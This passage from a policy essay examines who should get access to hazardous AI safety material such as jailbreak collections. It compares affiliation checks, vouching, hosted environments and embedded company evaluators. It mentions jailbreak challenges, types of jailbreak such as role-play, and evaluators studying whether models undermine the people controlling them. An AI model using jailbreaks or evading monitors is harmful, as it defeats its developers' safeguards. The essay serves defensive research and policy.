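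Checking an applicant's affiliation is also quick, whereas reading their past work and calling people who know them could take a day. Academic datasets rarely have funding for that. The request form for the dataset in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) asks applicants for their institution and role, and a small team may have little else to judge them by.

Institutions can also secure dangerous material in ways that an individual often can't. Organizations that want to join the second tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must run background checks, control their staff's devices and limit what staff can send out of the network. A trustworthy independent researcher with one laptop could still be easy to steal from. Better security seems a stronger reason to prefer institutions than the idea that their employees have better intentions, although many university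 laboratories would also fail to meet these requirements.

When misuse could be catastrophic, a gate may be worth having even if it misses some attackers. If only one attacker applied in the earlier example, the gate would have a 60% chance of stopping them. Most people would accept 220 unfair refusals to cut the chance of a deadly epidemic by more than half, and they would be right, provided that the attacker couldn't get the material elsewhere and no fairer check would work as well.

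### The case against affiliation

Many of the known failures involved people or companies that had passed a check. Microsoft blamed the 2012 leak on a partner that had signed its NDA. Pesta had a university's backing when he misled the NIH. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was a contractor the NSA had cleared to see its secrets, and few institutions screen people as thoroughly.

Those failures don't prove that independents would be safer. Most of these gates admitted hardly any independents, so nearly everyone who could have leaked had an affiliation. To test the difference fairly, gatekeepers would have to admit comparable people from both groups to the same artifact and count the incidents, and none of them has done so.

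The failures show that an affiliation gives little evidence of what someone intends to do. A university hires professors for their research and teaching, and has no particular reason to ask whether they would misuse a jailbreak collection. It may not even know that one of them has requested it.

An institutional email address is even weaker evidence. The person in China who got the ABCD data in 2024 had faked their affiliation.

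Punishment is also a weak deterrent for the people an owner should fear most. The threat of losing a job will make a professor worry about a careless upload, but it won't deter somebody planning a mass killing, and a spy may expect to leave the country before anyone notices. Affiliation is therefore better at making honest people careful than at stopping determined attackers. That makes it a poor reason to trust someone with a weapon, though it does help protect genetic data, where carelessness causes many of the incidents.

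### Unequal access and lost research

Even with ordinary scientific data, gatekeepers treat applicants differently depending on their institution. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, sent 16,000 emails from fictional doctoral students to scientists who had promised to share their data on request. The team randomly varied each student's name, country, university and reason for asking.

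| What varied | More replies | Fewer replies |
|---|---|---|
| University's world rank | 150–155: 14.5% | 1001–1200: 12.4% |
| University's country | England: 14.4% | South Africa: 12.5% |
| Name | White English: 14.7% | Black South African: 12.1% |
| Reason for asking | Journal article: 13.5% | Course project: 13.3% |

Each of the first three gaps is only two or three percentage points, but because the team chose the details at random, nothing else about the students can explain them. The difference between the two reasons for asking was too small to be meaningful. The scientists responded to who the students were and where they studied, but apparently not to why they wanted the data.

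Most applicants never got a refusal they could challenge. When scientists replied, 94.5% of the replies were positive, with no significant difference between the groups, so the bias was in which applicants they ignored.

These scientists had little reason to fear an attack, so the experiment can't show how the owner of a hazardous artifact would behave. There is slight evidence that the bias may be worse for such artifacts. In a parallel experiment with 18,000 requests for copies of articles, the student's university made no detectable difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that scientists rely more on an institution's name when sharing data because it feels riskier than sharing an article. A jailbreak collection would presumably feel even riskier to share.

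Restrictions also reduce how much other scientists use the data. In a study of 1.5 million citations, the odds that a citing paper reused the data were 46% lower when the data was available only on request than when it was public. The odds fell by a further 12% if the citing researchers were mainly in poorer countries. The restricted data may be less useful, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap. But in the same team's survey of 376 researchers, 17% of those in poorer countries said that failing to get data had forced a student to change their thesis topic, compared with 8% elsewhere.

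Hosting the data doesn't remove the inequality. The US Census Bureau lets researchers analyse confidential records inside secure centres, after a background check and a detailed proposal. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, found that only 589 of more than 91,000 economics papers used these records. Those papers were 50% more likely to appear in one of the top five journals than the same economist's other papers.

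Established economists got most of that benefit. Of the papers that used the records, 59% had an author who had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38% of other papers, and 42% had an author from one of the ten leading departments, compared with 35%. One administrator said that an hour's commute to a secure centre was enough to stop a researcher from applying. Distance, at least, can be fixed. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) found that opening more centres increased use of the records.

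Firms with an early advantage can extend it. A security firm can qualify for Anthropic's second tier with a recent credit for finding a flaw, and a company's own attack team can cite its conference talks. Firms that already have a strong model will earn both more easily. If the same few groups keep getting access, they will also become the only people qualified to advise on whom to admit next.

Security rules can make research more expensive even for researchers who are granted access. After the United States tightened its rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens, the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, according to *Pathogen Security*. It also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. If anthrax research had fallen by the same proportion, it would still have produced about 11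 papers per million dollars.

The rules can't account for all of the remaining drop. Funding rose sharply after the attacks of September 2001, and the kind of research may have changed too. The total number of papers on the two pathogens went up. The rules probably made this research more expensive, by an unknown amount, without stopping it.

Delay may do more damage in AI research than in health research, because AI systems change quickly. *ReLEAF* (2026), a proposal for sharing education data, cites waits of 8 to 15 months at three British health-data providers. A medical record will usually be just as useful after a year, but a jailbreak collection might arrive after developers have replaced the models it was meant to test.

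Belonging to an institution can add another delay. *After the Award* (2026) describes a scientist at an American university whose team had been awarded access by an AI provider. The university told staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even free AI products, so the scientist had to ask permission to use what the provider had already granted. An independent researcher would not have needed that permission, though this is a single case, told by the scientist involved.

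Peer review is the easiest of these problems to solve. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, withholds its working attacks from the public but may give journal reviewers, affected companies and accredited laboratories logged, time-limited access to them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends similar access for authorized auditors, so that readers don't have to take a developer's word for a result.

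Reviewers can confirm that an attack worked as described, but they seldom have time to repeat the whole study, and they won't put the data to uses its owners never thought of. The scientists most likely to find such uses are people the owners don't know, and a list of accredited laboratories excludes anyone who works alone.

### What independent researchers find

Mosk's data on about 176,000 flaws made public between January 2024 and October 2026 gives some idea of how much software security depends on outsiders. Individuals credited without an affiliation found 52.6% of the flaws, software companies' own staff found 4.0%, and other organizations found 16.5%. The rest have no named finder.

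The figure exaggerates what independents contribute. Some of those individuals have jobs in security but didn't mention them, and companies often don't record who on their staff found a flaw. Many of the flaws were in WordPress plugins and small web applications, where a flaw matters less than one in Windows. But before the Glasswing launch, individuals found 34.4% of the flaws in the members' products, which include some of the world's most important software. A strict affiliation gate might well exclude these people.

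Google paid 632 outside researchers in 68 countries for bug reports in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), though some worked for other companies or universities. A gatekeeper that recognized only well-known Western institutions would exclude many of them.

Glasswing tested what happens when member companies get a powerful model and outsiders don't. Mosk followed 7,237 external researchers who found flaws in 2024. Those who had worked only on the members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in software from other companies outside China. They kept looking for flaws, and other companies' customers probably benefited. But part of the drop may have started before the launch, so the model may not have caused all of it.

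Outsiders as a group kept finding flaws in the members' software. Their reports roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. They found flaws that the members had missed or not yet fixed, even though only the members had Mythos Preview. Nobody knows what the outsiders would have found with the same model. Some of them might also have misused it, which is why Anthropic kept them out.

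There is much less evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that 183 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in an early test of its classifiers and found none. In February 2025 the company opened a week-long public challenge, and someone found a universal jailbreak. The challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

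Anthropic had changed the classifiers in the meantime to refuse fewer harmless questions, and it offered a larger top prize, so it would be wrong to credit openness alone. The public challenge does show that a company can let strangers attack its defences under supervision and learn from it. Anthropic could make the comparison more useful by publishing how many successful participants had institutional backing.

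## Ways to grant access without relying on an employer

Anthropic could open its jailbreak challenge to strangers because it gave them only a chat window. Sharing a collection of working jailbreaks is riskier, so its owner still has to choose between applicants. But an applicant's employer is only one basis for that choice, and people in other fields have tried most of the alternatives.

### Vouching

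An owner can ask someone it already trusts about the applicant. Linux distributors need someone to vouch for them before they can join the linux-distros mailing list, and Debian, a distribution run by volunteers, wants an existing developer to support each newcomer. This takes little more than a phone call. The person vouching also has something to lose if the owner records who recommended whom and stops listening to people who recommend badly.

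People tend to vouch for their friends. Someone who has just left a famous laboratory can find two people to vouch for them in an afternoon, while an equally careful researcher in Dhaka may not know anyone the owner has heard of. Owners can reduce this bias by accepting recommendations from people who know only the applicant's work, such as an engineer who handled one of their bug reports. They can also accept a good track record instead of a recommendation. Some bias will remain, but requiring an affiliation also favours the well connected, and it is harder to get a university job than to impress an engineer with one good report.

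### A record of responsible disclosure

The owner of a hazardous artifact can consider whether an applicant has found a serious flaw before and kept it quiet until the company fixed it, since handling the artifact requires the same discretion. The evidence is often public and takes minutes to check. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, invites researchers to private programmes based partly on their past reports.

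People who find jailbreaks have more trouble building a track record because the NDAs in private bounty programs stop them from describing their best work. Anthropic and OpenAI could fix this with little effort by giving participants a signed statement that they reported a valid jailbreak and kept to the terms.

A patient attacker can also build a good track record. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, compression software found in many Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they hid a backdoor in the software. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that logins had slowed slightly. Few criminals would spend two years to get a set of jailbreaks, but an intelligence service might do so for model weights or an unpublished attack on encryption, so a good track record shouldn't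 be enough to get access to artifacts like those.

### Reviewing the project

The artifact's owner can judge the planned work instead of the person requesting access. NIH committees do some of this, and NTI's framework would require it for copies of the riskiest biological tools. This approach suits independent researchers because a plan can be sound without an employer behind it. The main drawback is that someone who knows the field well enough to spot a bad plan has to spend an hour or two reviewing each one.

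Reviewing a request can also reduce how much the owner needs to share. Someone measuring how many jailbreaks a filter catches needs the prompts but not the harmful answers, so the owner can leave the answers out.

Bryan Pesta got NIH data by submitting a plan he didn't follow, so the owner also has to check that applicants follow their plans. This is much easier if they work on the owner's computers.

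### One vetting body for several owners

When a researcher wants data from several owners, each owner may check them separately. In Britain, a researcher with a relevant degree or enough experience can become accredited to use confidential official statistics by taking a course and passing a test. Several secure data services recognize the accreditation, though each project still needs its own approval. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards group, has a technical format for passing approvals between databases. The format records whether a claim about a researcher came from the researcher, a colleague or an institution's signing official, so each owner can decide which claims to trust. The proposed jailbreak clearinghouse could provide a similar service for AI attack data.

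A shared vetting body lets owners split the cost of careful checks, but its mistakes affect all of them. Suppose five owners hold similar jailbreaks, and each independently rejects 20% of honest applicants and admits 40% of attackers. If applicants apply to all five, an honest one has a 0.03% chance of being rejected everywhere (0.2⁵), and an attacker has a 92% chance of being admitted by at least one owner (1 − 0.6⁵). If one body with the same error rates decided for all five, the attacker's chance of admission would fall to 40%, but the honest applicant's chance of getting nothing would rise to 20%. Shared vetting would be much safer, but it would be fair only if rejected applicants could appeal.

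### Staged access

An owner who is unsure about someone can give them a little material at first and more if they behave well. OpenAI and Anthropic have access tiers, but under their published rules people move up mainly by supplying more evidence about themselves or their organization. Bloomfield and colleagues come closer to basing access on conduct. They suggest software could score each planned job on a secure system before it runs, taking into account the data involved and how much the host trusts the user. A high score would stop the job or send it to a person for review.

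Staged access requires monitoring, and it delays honest researchers who need everything at once. It also fails if an attacker waits for the stage that has what they want, as Jia Tan did. It works best when each stage grants only a little more access. A month of good conduct on a hosted system is weak evidence of what someone will do with a permanent copy.

### Redacted or delayed release

Some artifacts can go to everyone without vetting once the owner has removed the dangerous part or waited until it is no longer useful to attackers. The Linux distributors publish flaws within about two weeks, and the owner of a jailbreak collection could publish prompts a year after developers had blocked them. Some prompts would still work on downloaded copies of old models or help an attacker write new prompts. But students and others who only want to learn how jailbreaks work could use the old prompts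 without applying for access.

Delaying access doesn't help someone building a defence against current attacks. Redacting the details an attacker needs often removes the ones another scientist needs to check the result.

### The Five Safes

In a trusted research environment, researchers bring their code to the data and staff check what leaves. Many hosts of these environments organize their rules around the Five Safes, a framework that British official statisticians developed in the early 2000s. The host considers people, projects, data, settings and outputs together, so strict settings can partly make up for a weaker check on people. This makes the framework useful for applicants without an employer.

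Bloomfield and colleagues point to OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers study the health records of tens of millions of patients in England. A team led from Oxford University built it in 2020 to study COVID-19. Researchers write and test their code on invented records. OpenSAFELY then runs the code on the real records, inside the secure systems of the companies that supply doctors' software, and keeps a public log of every run. The table shows how the same approach could work for jailbreaks.

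| Part | What the host has to decide | OpenSAFELY | A jailbreak collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Whether the user will follow the rules | Approved researchers with training in handling confidential data | Identity check, plus a voucher or a disclosure record |
| Projects | Whether the work is a proper use of the data | NHS England approves each study | A short plan, such as training a detector |
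| Data | How little the user can manage with | Records without names, and only the details the study needs | Prompts without the harmful answers |
| Settings | Whether the user could take the data away | Code runs on the real records without the researcher browsing them | Code runs on the real prompts; the user practises on old ones |
| Outputs | Whether the results give the data away | Staff check tables and charts | Staff release scores, and test any trained model for memorized prompts |

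In many trusted research environments, users can read the data on screen. That is tolerable for a million medical records, which nobody could copy out by hand, but a universal jailbreak may be a single paragraph that someone could photograph or memorize. An owner of jailbreaks would do better to follow OpenSAFELY and let people run code on the prompts without reading them. The host could also add decoys, which Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for pathogen data. If a decoy jailbreak that existed nowhere else turned up in an AI company's logs, the host would know that the collection had leaked.

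None of this helps independent researchers unless the host lets individuals sign its access agreement without an institution.

### Which AI safety work needs a full copy

Measurement is the easiest work to do where the artifacts are held. A researcher can send the host a detector, and the host can run it on the jailbreaks and report the share it caught, along with its false alarms on harmless prompts. Someone checking a published result could do the same.

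Researchers could also train a detector on the host's systems, but taking it out is harder, because models sometimes memorize their training text. For models trained on the most hazardous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking the weights out. A small detector that outputs only yes or no probably reveals much less, though an attacker with a copy could try new jailbreaks on it until one evaded it. The host could avoid this by running the detector as an online service.

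Researchers studying a model deliberately trained to misbehave need access to its weights, but not necessarily a copy of them. A host with enough computing power could let researchers run their own code on the model's internal states. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hosted environments like this have worked at scale in health research, but that large AI training runs might need special computing clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company.

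A developer who wants to put a detector into a product needs a copy of the detector, but not the jailbreaks used to train it. Someone testing how a model behaves on a phone, or repeating an experiment years later, may need the model itself. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who run a model on their own machines keep the same version and don't depend on anyone else. But it also estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, took at least $200,000 of graphics processors in early 2025, not counting servers, so many independent researchers would need hosting even if the owner gave them the weights.

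Working on someone else's computers can also expose unpublished ideas. An AI company that hosted its critics could see what they were about to report, and a rival laboratory could copy a method. The host should therefore be independent of the companies whose models people are testing. It can do much of its monitoring by watching for unusual downloads and logins, without reading anyone's code. Staff would open the code only after an alarm, and the system would record each time they did. They would still have to read the results before release, so researchers would need to place some trust in the host.

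### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently started bringing in outsiders to see material they won't send out. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

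Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

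OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
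- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is taking no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.
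- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the two have agreed in principle on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Goodfire** will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and publish some of what it learns.

In September Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

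These schemes give people outside the companies much better information, but for an individual researcher they mostly replace one affiliation requirement with another. Someone without an employer has to get a job at one of a few evaluation organizations, and at Transluce would also need OpenAI's approval. Large firms are joining too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

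The evaluators could also become a small group of insiders. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges probably asks too much in expecting a field this young to be as independent as financial auditors, but the ties are a good reason to use several evaluators. Those evaluators will also be targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

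Evaluators could extend access to more researchers by running tests on their behalf. For example, an independent researcher might send METR a detector, and METR could test it on jailbreaks inside Anthropic and report the score. Neither organization has announced such a service.

### One application under two systems

Suppose a researcher with no employer has found two serious flaws and published each only after the company fixed it. She asks for 1,000 universal jailbreaks to train a detector.

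When access strictly requires an affiliation, a researcher without an institutional email address is refused within a day or gets no reply, and nobody reads her disclosures. A first-year student with a university address and no record might get the whole file. The researcher could ask a professor to apply for her, but then the owner would have no agreement with the person doing the work, as happened when John Fuerst used Pesta's data. She could also train on open collections, but she would miss newer attacks.

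A combined design could handle the same request like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | She proves her identity, links to her two disclosures, names a voucher and sends a one-page plan |
| Days 2–9 | Staff ask both companies whether she waited for their fixes, and call the voucher |
| Day 10 | The owner must decide and give written reasons |
| Days 11–40 | She writes her code using old, blocked jailbreaks, and the host runs it on 100 current ones; she sees only scores |
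| From day 41 | If the logs look normal, the host trains the detector on all 1,000 |
| At the end | Staff check whether the detector reveals any prompts, then release it or run it as a service |

If the owner refuses her, perhaps because one company says she published too early, she can send her correspondence to a reviewer who doesn't work for the owner. The reviewer has another ten days and can overrule the decision. If the owner misses its deadline, the application goes to the same reviewer. A missed deadline doesn't automatically give her the jailbreaks, because then an attacker could flood the owner with applications and wait. Bloomfield and colleagues want similar deadlines and appeals for pathogen data.

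Under this arrangement, she can't read the jailbreaks that fooled her detector, so the detector will be harder to improve. The host could tell her what kind they were, such as role-play or requests in a rare language, and show her any that developers have since blocked.

Some attackers would still get through. If a dishonest applicant has a 50% chance of passing the identity check and a 30% chance of passing the checks on their record and the person vouching for them, they have a 15% chance of passing both stages, assuming the two are independent. The true figure is probably higher, because someone with a convincing false passport may also have a convincing false history. An attacker who got through could run code on the jailbreaks but could not download them.

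### Who pays

A small team, like the doctoral students who ran the malware collections, couldn't do all this alone. If each application took four hours of staff time and a dataset attracted eight applicants a month, vetting would take 384 hours a year, or nearly ten working weeks. Computers and appeals would add to the cost.

Most teams don't need to review applications themselves. They can put old jailbreaks behind a simple form and could deposit more dangerous material with a shared host. Like the platform proposed for pathogen data, the host might charge usage fees, but it would need to waive them for people without grants, or the fees would exclude people much as affiliation requirements do. AI companies could pay part of the host's costs, since they would benefit from better detectors. A budget of $1 million, one thousandth of what Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture, would pay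 a few people to read applications for several years.
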